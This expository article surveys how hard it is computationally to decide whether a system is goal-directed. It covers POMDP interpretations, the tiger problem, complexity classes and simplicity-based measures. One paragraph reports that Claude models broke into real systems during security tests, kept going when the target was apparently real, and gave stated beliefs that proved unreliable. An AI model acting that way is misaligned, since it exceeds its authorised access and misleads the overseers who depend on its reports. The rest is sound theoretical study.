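# The computational complexity of deciding whether a system is goal-directed

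## The question and the basic notions

People often explain a system's behaviour by naming a goal and some beliefs. They say that a chess program moves its rook because it is trying to win, or that a thermostat turns off the boiler because it "thinks" the room is warm enough. The computational complexity of goal-directedness concerns how much computation it takes to decide whether such an explanation fits, and how that amount grows with the size of the system. No known theorem covers the whole subject. Relevant results come from planning under uncertainty, methods for inferring goals from actions, program verification, and research on the internal workings of neural networks.

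A simple example of a system is a machine with five internal states, numbered −2 to 2, that starts in state 0. At every tick it outputs A in state 2, B in state −2, and C in the three states between, then receives one of two inputs, *l* or *r*. From the middle states, *l* moves it up by one and *r* moves it down by one, while from 2 and −2 either input returns it to 0. A table of ten lines can describe the whole machine. It is a Moore machine, which means that its output depends only on its current state.

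Now suppose someone offers an account of what the machine is doing. It stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Output C means "listen", A means "open the right-hand door" and B "open the left-hand door". The inputs are noises from the left or the right, and the goal is to get the reward and avoid the tiger. There are three things to ask:

- Does this stated goal fit the machine's behaviour?
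- If nobody has proposed a goal, does any goal of a given kind fit?
- Can anyone show that no goal of that kind fits?

The tiger story comes from *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998). With five states, we can answer all three questions by hand.

### Where the question comes from

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. One could trace the electricity through its parts (the physical stance) or work through its program (the design stance), but by 1971 the best chess computers had become too complex for either, even for their designers. The third way, which Dennett named the intentional stance, is to ask which move would be most rational given the aims of chess, its rules and the information the computer has. He regarded the choice to adopt this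 stance as a practical one, and whether the computer "really" has beliefs makes no difference to the calculation.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argued that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it predicts a system's behaviour is an objective fact. This matters because an algorithm can only decide a question that has a definite answer. Dennett also noted that a lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This description fits perfectly but predicts nothing we did not already know, so a useful version of the question has to specify which goals and beliefs are allowed.

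McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, turned Dennett's idea into mathematics by asking whether a system's behaviour is consistent with optimal action towards some goal. They leave open whether a system that meets this criterion is a "true" agent. They also assume the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, not just what it has done so far.

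Interest in the question has grown with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Both their goals and their beliefs matter for safety. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) points out that a drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, and that even the pizza drone is dangerous if its map marks a highway as the delivery address. Yet there is no established way to tell what goal an agent has, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). An agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability, and an agent with a bad goal may behave well as long as doing so serves that goal. In one of the paper's tests, a language model had to reach a goal square on a grid that also held a useless key. It picked up the key in 17% of its runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the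 key. Counting moves isn't enough to tell whether the model wanted the key or just made mistakes.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran into the same difficulty after several of them broke into real computer systems during security tests. In July 2026 it reported that the models had apparently believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that claim, saying it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. When its researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company also found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is weaker than showing that no other goal fits the models' behavior.

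### Tasks, rewards and policies

Judging whether behaviour is rational requires a model of the task. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, and a numerical reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on expected reward. Since a task may go on for ever, a reward $t$ steps ahead is usually multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

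The tiger task has two states, tiger on the left and tiger on the right. Listening gives a reward of −1, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and opening the other door gives +10. Once a door opens, the tiger moves behind a random door and a new round begins. If the agent could see the tiger, its optimal policy would be a two-line table listing an action for each state. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it would earn 10 at every step, for a discounted total of 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200.

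The agent cannot see the tiger, however, and that makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP adds a set of observations and a rule $O(s',a,o)$ for the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Here listening points to the correct side with probability 0.85. The agent can keep track of what it knows in a belief state $b$, a probability for each hidden state, which Bayes' rule updates after every action and observation:

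$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

If the tiger is equally likely to be on either side at first, one noise on the left raises the probability that it is there to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.97. A noise on the left and a noise on the right cancel out, so the probability depends only on one side's lead, meaning how many more noises have come from that side than from the other. The five-state machine stores this lead. The table compares the machine's two sensible options at each lead, again with $\gamma = 0.95$. The totals include all later rewards, assuming the agent follows the machine's rule afterwards.

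| Lead of one side | Belief that the tiger is there | Immediate reward for opening the other door | Total if it opens now | Total if it listens again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 | −26.6 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 11.9 | 21.4 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 | 25.1 | 24.4 |

The machine listens at leads of 0 and 1 and opens a door at 2, which is the better choice in each case, so its behavior fits the stated goal. (Not being able to see the tiger lowers the value from 200 to 19.4.) But the goal fits only together with a belief about how accurate listening is. Kaelbling and colleagues found that if listening is right only 65% of the time, the optimal policy waits for a lead of five. A counter for that needs eleven states, and the five-state machine would open doors much too early.

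The other two questions need a family of goals. Suppose the penalty for opening the tiger's door is $x$ instead of 100, where $x$ is any positive number, and everything else stays the same. Repeating the comparisons in the table with $x$ as an unknown shows that the machine is optimal for every $x$ from about 29 to about 123, so infinitely many goals in the family fit. Swapping outputs A and B makes the machine open the door the noises point to, and then no value of $x$ makes it optimal. When it opens that door, the other door has the higher expected reward whatever the penalty, and the next round starts afresh either way. This short argument rules out every goal in the family, which nobody could do by trying values of $x$ one at a time.

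### How to measure the difficulty of a question

Complexity theory deals with decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions asked about every input of some kind, such as every Moore machine paired with every proposed goal. It measures how the number of steps, or the amount of memory, that an algorithm needs grows with the length of the input. A question about one particular machine has no interesting complexity, because a program could simply print the right answer. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length $n$. Exponential growth is much faster, even for modest inputs. At $n = 60$, $n^2$ is 3,600, while $2^n$ is about $1.15 \times 10^{18}$, which would take about 36 years at a billion steps a second.

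Researchers sort decision problems into classes by what it takes to answer them.

| Class | What puts a problem there | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm answers it in polynomial time | Is there a route of under 100 km between two towns on a road map? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check | Can a school fit its exams into ten time slots so that no pupil has two at once? |
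| coNP | Every "no" has a short proof that is quick to check | Is it impossible to fit the exams into ten slots? |
| Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | The question has the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?", or the reverse, with each choice and reply short and the outcome quick to check | Can a factory preset half the switches on a device so that nothing the customer does with the rest will blow the fuse? |
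| PSPACE | An algorithm answers it in polynomial memory, however long it runs | Can a sliding-block puzzle get from this position to that one? |
| Undecidable | No algorithm answers it for every input | Will a given computer program ever stop? |

The exam problem shows the asymmetry between NP and coNP. Anyone can check a proposed timetable in minutes, but if no valid timetable exists, there may be no comparably short proof of that. The second level of the hierarchy matters for goals because an optimal policy is one that no rival beats, so "some goal makes this policy optimal" has the form "there is a goal such that, for every rival policy, ...". That form suggests how hard the problem could be, but the problem may be easier. In the tiger task, for example, a handful of comparisons replaced a check against every rival.

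Each class in the table down to PSPACE contains P, and PSPACE contains them all. Nobody has proved that any of these classes differ, even P and PSPACE, so statements about difficulty are nearly always comparisons. These comparisons use reductions. A reduction is a polynomial-time translation of every input of one problem into an input of another that has the same answer. For example, exam scheduling reduces to seating guests at a wedding. Each exam becomes a guest, each pair of exams with a pupil in common becomes two guests who have quarrelled, and the ten slots become ten large tables. The guests can be seated with no quarrelling pair at the same table exactly when the exams can be scheduled without a clash. A fast method for seating would therefore also give a fast method for scheduling, so seating is at least as hard as scheduling. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to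 it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The terms coNP-hard and PSPACE-hard are defined the same way. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and finding one would prove that P equals NP. These labels describe the worst inputs of each size, which may be unlike the ones people meet in practice.

Undecidability, by contrast, is an absolute limit and rests on no unproved assumption. Alan Turing proved the classic case in 1936. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program stops on a given input. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text, and does the opposite. When run on its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, so H cannot exist.

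Some hard problems become easy when one feature of the input is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time $f(k)\cdot n^c$, where $n$ is the size of the input, $k$ measures the feature, $f$ can be any computable function and $c$ is a constant. One example is deciding whether ten cameras, placed at junctions, can watch all 10,000 corridors of a building. Any unwatched corridor needs a camera at one of its two ends, so the search splits in two at most ten times and takes about $2^{10} \times 10{,}000$, or ten million, steps. A harder problem is deciding whether a club of 10,000 people contains ten who all know each other. The obvious method tries every group of ten, of which there are about $3 \times 10^{33}$, and no known method runs in time $f(k)\cdot n^c$. The club problem is the standard example of a W[1]-hard problem. Showing that another problem is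 W[1]-hard means reducing a problem like this one to it while keeping the parameter small, and is the usual evidence that the other problem is not fixed-parameter tractable.

### Long tables and short programs

Complexity is measured relative to the length of the input, so the choice of encoding matters. An explicit encoding lists every state in a table. A succinct encoding gives a short program or circuit that generates the states and their transitions. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, describe an office robot by six features: its location, the tidiness of the lab, and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee. These give 400 states, and each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number.

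Forty such facts give $2^{40}$ states, about 1.1 trillion. A table of the next state for each, at five bytes an entry, takes up 5.5 terabytes for a single deterministic action. Yet a rule such as "every switch copies its left neighbour, and the first one flips" describes such a table in one line. An algorithm whose running time is the square of the number of states is polynomial in the size of the table, but it takes about $10^{24}$ steps even when its input is only the one-line rule.

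The road map and the sliding-block puzzle both involve deciding whether a path leads from one place to another, but the map shows every junction, while a small drawing of the puzzle represents a vast number of positions. The problem is in P for the map and PSPACE-complete for the puzzle. Kaelbling and colleagues considered it a weakness of their own planning methods that those methods need a list of every state.

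The system under study can also be given as a table, like the five-state machine, or as a program, like a neural network. If a network has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word-pieces, the number of possible texts made of 1,000 of them has nearly 4,700 digits, and the network assigns a response to each text. No one could write out a table that large, so the succinct version of each question applies to systems of this kind.

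## What it means to read beliefs and a goal into a system

In the tiger story, each state of the five-state machine matched a belief about the tiger, and each output matched a sensible action. To ask how hard such a match is to find, we need an exact definition of one. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, proposed a definition with two conditions: the beliefs must change according to Bayes' rule, and each output must be the best action given the current belief. Unlike Dennett, who asked whether treating a system as rational helps to predict it, they test only whether the interpretation is consistent with how the system works, which they assume the observer already knows exactly.

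### Biehl and Virgo's definition

The system is a stochastic Moore machine, whose state changes can be random. A rule $\mu(m' \mid i,m)$ gives the probability that input $i$ takes the machine from state $m$ to state $m'$, and a function $\omega(m)$ gives its output in state $m$.

An interpretation consists of a POMDP and a map. The machine's outputs are the POMDP's actions, and its inputs are the observations. Biehl and Virgo combine the POMDP's transition and observation rules into one, $\kappa(h',i \mid h,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in hidden state $h$ leads to hidden state $h'$ and produces input $i$. The hidden states and the reward $r(h,a)$ are part of the interpretation and need not exist physically, and the machine never receives the reward.

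The interpretation map $\psi$ assigns each machine state $m$ a belief $\psi(h \mid m)$, a probability for each hidden state $h$. For the tiger machine, the map assigns a probability that the tiger is on the left of 0.03 in state −2, 0.15 in state −1, 0.5 in state 0, 0.85 in state 1 and 0.97 in state 2. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) introduced such maps for systems that only draw inferences, and Biehl and Virgo added actions and goals.

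Not every map will do. Whenever input $i$ can take the machine from $m$ to $m'$, the belief at $m'$ has to be the Bayesian update of the belief at $m$:

$$\psi(h' \mid m') = \frac{\sum_h \kappa(h',i \mid h,\omega(m))\,\psi(h \mid m)}{\sum_{h,h''} \kappa(h'',i \mid h,\omega(m))\,\psi(h \mid m)}$$

For example, the tiger machine's move from state 1 to state 2 satisfies the condition because a noise on the left raises the belief from 0.85 to 0.97. If a machine's next state is random, every state it could move to must carry the same updated belief. When the denominator is zero, the input is impossible under the interpretation, and the condition does not restrict the machine's next state.

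The second condition is that $\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m))$, where $\pi^*(b)$ is the optimal action at belief $b$. This is the action that reaches the maximum in the Bellman equation,

$$V^*(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_h b(h)\,r(h,a) + \gamma \sum_i \Pr(i \mid b,a)\, V^*(b_{a,i}) \Big],$$

where $V^*(b)$ is the most that any policy can expect to earn from belief $b$, and $b_{a,i}$ is the updated belief after action $a$ and input $i$. The comparison of opening a door with listening again, in the tiger task, was an instance of this maximisation.

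The definition requires exact Bayesian updating, so a machine that rounds its probabilities does not qualify, however small the error. But several machine states may share a belief, so the machine can also keep track of things unrelated to the task. Biehl and Virgo apply the word "agent" to the pair of machine and POMDP. According to *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), one machine can belong to several such pairs, and the observer chooses which map to use.

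Neither condition depends on the machine's real surroundings. Suppose someone connects the tiger machine's two microphones the wrong way round. About 97% of the doors it opens will now have the tiger behind them, yet the interpretation fits exactly as well as before, because the machine still updates its supposed beliefs correctly and acts optimally on them, even though they are false. Biehl and Virgo allow this deliberately. They contrast their approach with earlier work on the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience. That work derives a system's model from its actual environment, so it does not allow such mistakes. Biehl and Virgo even allow an interpretation in which a machine with no outputs is "acting" on the hidden states. For safety purposes, it seems right to allow false beliefs, since Levine's pizza drone has a goal even though its map is mislabelled.

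### Sondik's example

To show that machines of this kind exist, Biehl and Virgo built one from a task that E. J. Sondik solved in 1978. Its state is a number $m$ between 0 and 1, and its output switches at 0.1188. With their fractions simplified, its rules are:

| State | Output | Next state after input 1 | Next state after input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m$ below 0.1188 | 1 | $(5-3m)/(20+6m)$ | $(10-6m)/(15-3m)$ |
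| $m$ at least 0.1188 | 2 | $(36+9m)/(60+5m)$ | $(4+m)/(40-5m)$ |

These formulas make sense once we read $m$ as the probability that a hidden state is 1 rather than 2. Biehl and Virgo attach the following POMDP to the machine.

| Action | Hidden state | Chance of going from it to state 1 | Chance of input 1 on arriving in it | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −4 |
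| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −3 |

Suppose $m = 0.3$, so the output is 2. Before the next input arrives, the probability that the new hidden state is 1 is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.43. Input 2 has probability 0.1 in hidden state 1 and 0.6 in hidden state 2. If it arrives, Bayes' rule gives hidden state 1 a probability of 0.043/(0.043 + 0.342), or about 0.112. The machine's formula gives 4.3/38.5, which is the same number. Because 0.112 is below 0.1188, the output changes to 1. The other three formulas also agree with Bayes' rule for every value of $m$.

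Optimality is harder to check than the beliefs, because it requires solving the whole task rather than doing a few lines of arithmetic. Biehl and Virgo relied on Sondik's solution, but recalculating it shows that the payoffs they printed need correcting. If the payoffs are rewards, the machine acts wrongly when it is certain of hidden state 1, because output 1 would earn 4 and output 2 earns nothing, and with a discount factor of 0.9 later rewards do not make up the difference. Sondik's title refers to discounted costs, and if the payoffs are costs, output 1 is indeed better at low $m$ and output 2 at high $m$. But the best switching point is then about 0.164, not the machine's 0.1188. Raising the first cost from 4 to about 5.84 moves the best switching point to 0.1188, so the machine does solve a POMDP of this form, with costs counted as negative rewards.

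### Goals defined by outward behaviour

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) leaves out internal states and describes a system only by the probabilities of its outputs after each possible history of inputs and outputs. The paper calls this description a transducer and defines it step by step. A transducer gives a probability for each output and, after each pair of output and input, turns into another transducer.

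The supposed environment is a transducer facing the other way, which receives the system's outputs and returns its inputs. At every step it also gives one of two signals, "success" or "nothing", which the system does not receive. McGregor and colleagues call such an environment a teleo-environment. The goal is to make success happen at least once. If $S(\pi,\varepsilon)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ achieves this in teleo-environment $\varepsilon$, then $\pi$ is optimal when

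$$S(\pi',\varepsilon) \le S(\pi,\varepsilon) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi'.$$

In that case an observer may attribute to the system the beliefs and the goal that $\varepsilon$ represents. As in Biehl and Virgo's work, $\varepsilon$ need not resemble the real environment, and many different $\varepsilon$ may fit.

With no rewards to add up and no discounting, some familiar goals have no optimal policy. For example, if success means opening the door with the reward, and opening the tiger's door removes any further chance of success, it always helps to listen for longer before choosing. If there is also a 5% chance, after each tick spent listening, that the task ends without success, a short calculation shows that the five-state machine is optimal and succeeds about 85% of the time.

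A teleo-environment combines beliefs and a goal in one mathematical object, even though, as Levine observes, beliefs concern what is true and goals concern what is good. The goal affects how the beliefs have to change. Suppose that a system's goal is to succeed at least once. It succeeds on its first step with probability 0.9 and enters situation X, and otherwise enters situation Y. It cannot tell which situation it is in. In X, action A would bring a second success, while in Y, action B would bring a first one. Ordinary Bayesian updating makes X nine times as likely as Y, which favours A. But a second success does not help meet the goal, so the system should choose B, which raises the chance of at least one success from 0.9 to 1.

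McGregor and colleagues therefore update the attributed beliefs as if the system had also learned that it had not yet succeeded, whether or not that is true. They call this value-laden filtering. One can instead keep ordinary Bayesian updating by altering the teleo-environment so that success can occur only once.

### Behaviour or structure?

The Sondik machine shows how much it matters whether a definition includes internal states. Divide its states into a low range (below 0.1188), a middle range (from there to about 0.472) and a high range. The inputs then move the machine between ranges in a fixed way:

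| Range | Output | After input 1 | After input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | Middle | High |
| Middle | 2 | High | Low |
| High | 2 | High | Middle |

So a three-state machine can reproduce all of the original's outputs if it starts in the matching state, and any teleo-environment that fits one machine fits the other. But the three-state machine fails Biehl and Virgo's definition for this POMDP. Input 1 keeps the machine in its high state, so the belief assigned to that state must stay the same under the update, and only a belief of about 0.663 does. If input 2 arrives and then input 1, the machine returns to the high state, but Bayes' rule now gives 0.613, so the same state would need two different beliefs. The three-state machine does the task just as well as the original without a separate state for each belief the task calls for.

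Researchers usually call a definition behavioural if it depends only on what a system does, and mechanistic if it requires something inside the system that represents the goal and something that pursues it. Biehl and Virgo's definition falls between the two because it requires the system's internal states to track beliefs but doesn't require any part of the system to store the reward.

AI safety researchers have disagreed about which kind of definition is better. *Focus* (adamShimi, 2020) held that a system can have a goal and be bad at accomplishing it. The next post in the same series on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argued that goal-directedness is a property of a system's behaviour, not its structure. It reasoned that people care about goals because of what a system will do. If two systems would act alike in every possible situation, they are equally dangerous,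 so a useful definition should not separate them. On this view, looking inside a system is a way to work out its behaviour, but is not part of what "having a goal" means.

Several readers disagreed with defining goals by behaviour. One compared goals to anger, which people can hide or fake and which is easier to understand as an internal state. Another objected that goals cause behaviour, so the definition reverses cause and effect. A practical objection was that nobody ever sees a system's complete behaviour. It may be hard to tell from a Go program's games whether it searches through future moves or chooses moves using a trained network alone, but knowing which it does helps to predict its play in untested positions.

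The practical objection is a good one, but it concerns evidence more than definitions. If we knew a system's complete behaviour, knowing its structure as well would not improve our predictions. But we usually have only a program and some test results, so Arghal and colleagues combine tests of behaviour with evidence from inside the model. When studying complexity, we can define a goal by behaviour and still give the algorithm the system's program as input. The program determines the complete behaviour, although computing it may take a very long time.

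Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that both kinds of definition face the same problem. Behavioural tests and probes of a network's internal states both have trouble distinguishing the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it in under a certain number of minutes. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right about the choice of model. But once someone has fixed the model and listed the goals to consider, whether any of them fits has a definite answer, and an algorithm can look for it. More than one goal can fit, as both tennis goals might.

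### The three questions as decision problems

To state checking, finding and ruling out as decision problems, we assume that the machine has finitely many states and that every probability and reward is a fraction, so that the input can be written out in full. (The Sondik machine has a state for every number from 0 to 1, so it would need a different encoding, such as the formulas that define it.) An interpretation consists of a POMDP $P$, including its discount factor, and a map $\psi$. It fits machine $M$ if it meets both of Biehl and Virgo's conditions.

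| Problem | Input | What is held fixed | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | $M$, $P$ and $\psi$ | The whole interpretation | Does $(P,\psi)$ fit $M$? |
| Finding | $M$ and a description of a family $F$ of interpretations | Whatever all members of $F$ have in common | Does some $(P,\psi)$ in $F$ fit $M$? |
| Ruling out | $M$ and a description of $F$ | Whatever all members of $F$ have in common | Does every $(P,\psi)$ in $F$ fail to fit $M$? |

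The choice of $F$ matters a great deal. In the tiger task with an unknown penalty, $F$ fixed everything except one number in the reward. Standard inverse planning fixes the environment and leaves the whole reward function unknown. A much larger family leaves the environment, the beliefs and the reward all open and limits only their size, for example to ten hidden states and numbers of at most eight digits. Some restriction is necessary, because McGregor and colleagues proved that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment.

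Biehl and Virgo suggested an algorithm that would try to find a POMDP interpretation of a given machine, but they did not construct it. A 2022 method by Kenton and colleagues for discovering agents also takes account of how the system was made. McGregor and colleagues think that inferring the goal and the beliefs together from a policy alone would probably be computationally infeasible, but they have not proved this.

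Each problem also has a behavioural version, whose input contains the machine's starting state and, for a POMDP, a starting belief, instead of a map. The machine passes if no other policy would achieve a higher expected reward or, for a teleo-environment, a higher probability of success. The two versions can give different answers. With the corrected costs and a suitable starting belief, the three-state machine passes the behavioural check for Sondik's task, but no map makes it pass the structural one.

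Finding and ruling out always have opposite answers, so an algorithm that decides one also decides the other. But a "yes" to finding can be supported by a single example, which others can check if checking is feasible, while a "yes" to ruling out needs an argument that covers the whole family, as with the tiger machine whose outputs were swapped.

Some definitions give a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes or no. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) develops one such measure, which becomes a decision problem when combined with a threshold. Any of these problems can also take the machine, the POMDP or both as input in succinct form.

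## Why every system passes unless the interpretation is restricted

The machine with swapped outputs is not optimal under any penalty for meeting the tiger, but only because the rest of the task stayed fixed. If we can choose the whole interpretation freely, every machine passes, including this one.

### Two rewards that fit anything

The quickest way to make the swapped machine pass is to set every reward to zero and leave the doors, noises and beliefs unchanged. Every policy then earns the same total, so the swapped machine is optimal, and so is a machine that listens forever.

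Even if we exclude this trick by requiring the machine's policy to be the only optimal one, another reward meets the requirement. In this version, a hidden state replaces the tiger. It copies the machine's own state and follows the same table, with inputs *l* and *r* arriving at random. The reward is 1 if the output is the one the machine would give in that state, and 0 otherwise. We interpret each machine state as certainty that the hidden state matches it, and Bayes' rule preserves this certainty because both follow the same table. The machine receives 1 at every step, for a total of 20 with a discount factor of 0.95. A policy that gives a different output after only one sequence of $t$ inputs loses $0.95^t \times 2^{-t}$, which is tiny for large $t$ but never zero.

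Shah gives the general form of this construction in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. Let $U(h,a)$ be 1 if the policy would take action $a$ after history $h$, and 0 otherwise. Every policy maximises the $U$ defined from it in this way. (If the task can end early, the reward must also stop for good after the first action that departs from the policy, or another policy might give up one reward to keep the task going.) Shah was responding to "coherence arguments", which show that if someone violates expected utility theory, some other strategy does better than theirs in at least one situation and never does worse. Some people had concluded from these arguments that a very capable AI would have to pursue goals in a dangerous way. Shah argues that maximising some utility function can't imply this, because every policy does so.

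*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that the argument is sound, but suggests asking whether it is a good idea to model a system as a maximiser, rather than whether it is possible. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence still creates pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, meaning behaviour that consistently makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. That may be right, but it concerns which systems are likely to come into existence, whereas a decision problem has to cover every machine that someone could write down.

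### Unique optimality and determinism

McGregor and colleagues proved that a policy is deterministic if and only if some teleo-environment makes it the only optimal policy.

Suppose first that the policy is deterministic. The proof builds an environment that, at every step, sends a random input and signals success with probability 3/4. If the system ever gives an output that the policy would not have given, success becomes impossible. The policy itself never does this, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. Any other policy departs from it after some sequence of inputs, and this can happen before the first success, so any other policy does worse. For example, a policy that differs from the tiger machine only after one particular sequence of ten inputs fails with probability $2^{-10} \times 4^{-11}$, or about one in 4.3 billion.

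Suppose the policy tosses a fair coin at some point to choose between A and B. Compare it with two otherwise identical policies, one that always chooses A at that point and one that always chooses B. Its probability of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well. A random policy can therefore be optimal, but it is never the only optimal policy.

McGregor and colleagues describe this as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because determinism is the only distinctive feature of agents' behavior that a test could detect. They also doubt that it is ever useful to explain a real agent by saying that it believes it must act exactly as it does or fail. Dennett's example of a lectern interpreted as wanting to stay where it is has the same problem. Their framework provides no way to tell which interpretations are better than others, and they suspect that the answer has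 to do with limited computing resources.

The unrestricted question is therefore trivial to answer. If we ask whether any interpretation fits, a program that always prints "yes" is correct. If we require unique optimality, we only need to check whether the machine is deterministic. For a machine given as a table, an algorithm can list the pairs of states that the same inputs could lead to and check whether their outputs ever differ. With $n$ states there are at most $n^2$ pairs.

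Even this check for randomness is PSPACE-complete when the machine is given as a program, though this rests on a short argument rather than a published theorem. Suppose the machine tosses a coin at the start, treats its inputs as moves in a sliding-block puzzle, and reveals the result of the toss only if the puzzle is solved. Its behaviour is then random exactly when the puzzle has a solution. This difficulty comes from the puzzle and has nothing to do with goals, so any difficulty that concerns goals has to come from the restriction we choose to place on the interpretation.

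### Requiring a simple explanation

One way to restrict the interpretation is to fix the environment or limit the rewards, as inverse planning does. A more general way is to require the explanation to be simple. The copying reward is about as complicated as the machine it explains, whereas the rules of chess are much simpler than a good chess program. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has tried to define goal-directedness using this difference.

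The standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$. A string of a million sevens has a low $K$, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a $K$ close to a million. Changing the programming language changes $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages, so a fixed limit on the length of a goal would allow different goals in different languages. Kosoy instead considered requiring the policy to take far more bits to describe than the prior $\zeta$ (the system's beliefs about its environment) and the utility function $U$ (its goal) that justify it.

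With $K$ as the measure, no policy with a computable prior can pass. "The optimal policy for $U$ and $\zeta$" is already a description of the policy, so

$$K(\pi) \le K(U) + K(\zeta) + c$$

for some constant $c$. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every line of play is short, though it would take far too long to run. Playing well in a reasonable time is the hard part, and $K$ ignores time.

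Kosoy therefore defined a complexity measure $C$ that includes the resources used in computing. A program writes out a circuit, and the circuit runs the policy one step at a time. $C$ is a weighted sum of the program's length, the circuit's size and memory, and the time and memory needed to write the circuit. Times enter as logarithms, so searching through every string of $n$ bits adds about as much to $C$ as storing $n$ bits. A default prior $\zeta_0$ weights each environment, a finite POMDP, in proportion to $2^{-C}$.

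A policy $\pi$ has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least $g$ if there are some $\zeta$ and $U$ such that

$$C(\pi') \ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + C(U) + g$$

for every policy $\pi'$ that achieves at least as much expected utility as $\pi$. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $\zeta$ departs from the default prior. It is infinite if $\zeta$ completely rules out something that $\zeta_0$ allows. In words, $g$ is high when some cheap set of beliefs and cheap goal set a standard that only expensive policies can reach. The policy need not be optimal.

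One reader objected that a short wrapper can turn any policy into a reward for following it and turn that reward back into the policy, so the policy would never be much more complex than its goal. Kosoy replied that this is true of the contrived reward, which is why that reward gives a $g$ of about zero. A policy gets a high score only if some other, much simpler goal also justifies it.

The tiger machine gets a low score even though the tiger story fits it perfectly. The formula applies to $\pi$ itself as well as to its rivals, so $g$ can't exceed the description length of the policy. The machine's table holds only about 31 bits of information, and stating the tiger task takes more.

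Kosoy also meant the formula to block cheating through the prior, but with the usual definition of the divergence it seems to leave a gap. Take a machine that outputs a fixed list of coin flips. Let the prior $\zeta$ be 99% certain of an environment that rewards outputting this list and stops giving rewards after the first mistake, and let the other 1% be $\zeta_0$. Since $\zeta$ gives everything at least a hundredth of the weight that $\zeta_0$ does, the divergence is at most $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits, however long the list is. With a discount factor of 0.999, any policy that does as well must reproduce roughly the first 4,600 flips, which almost always takes about 4,600 bits. The machine therefore gets a score in the thousands for a goal that we constructed from its own outputs. Penalizing the full description length of $\zeta$, as the formula already does for $U$, would close this gap.

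### Simplicity and the true goal

Even a good measure of simplicity might pick out the wrong goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows a person's policy $\pi$ and environment completely and wants to work out what the person values. People make systematic mistakes, so the observer has to infer both a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the policy if $p(R) = \pi$.

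Without further assumptions, every reward function fits a person's behaviour $\pi$, because the planner might ignore the reward and always return $\pi$. Whatever a helper does for that person, there is some fitting reward function under which the helper's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails, in four steps:

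1. No pair that fits is much simpler than the policy, because a short program can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward.
2. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as the policy, because short programs can build them from it.
3. A pair that matches our own judgement of the person is more complex, since it also has to separate their biases from their preferences.
4. Reversing the signs of both parts of any pair gives another pair that fits. The new planner treats every reward as a punishment and every punishment as a reward, so the behaviour stays the same while the goal becomes its opposite. This adds very little complexity.

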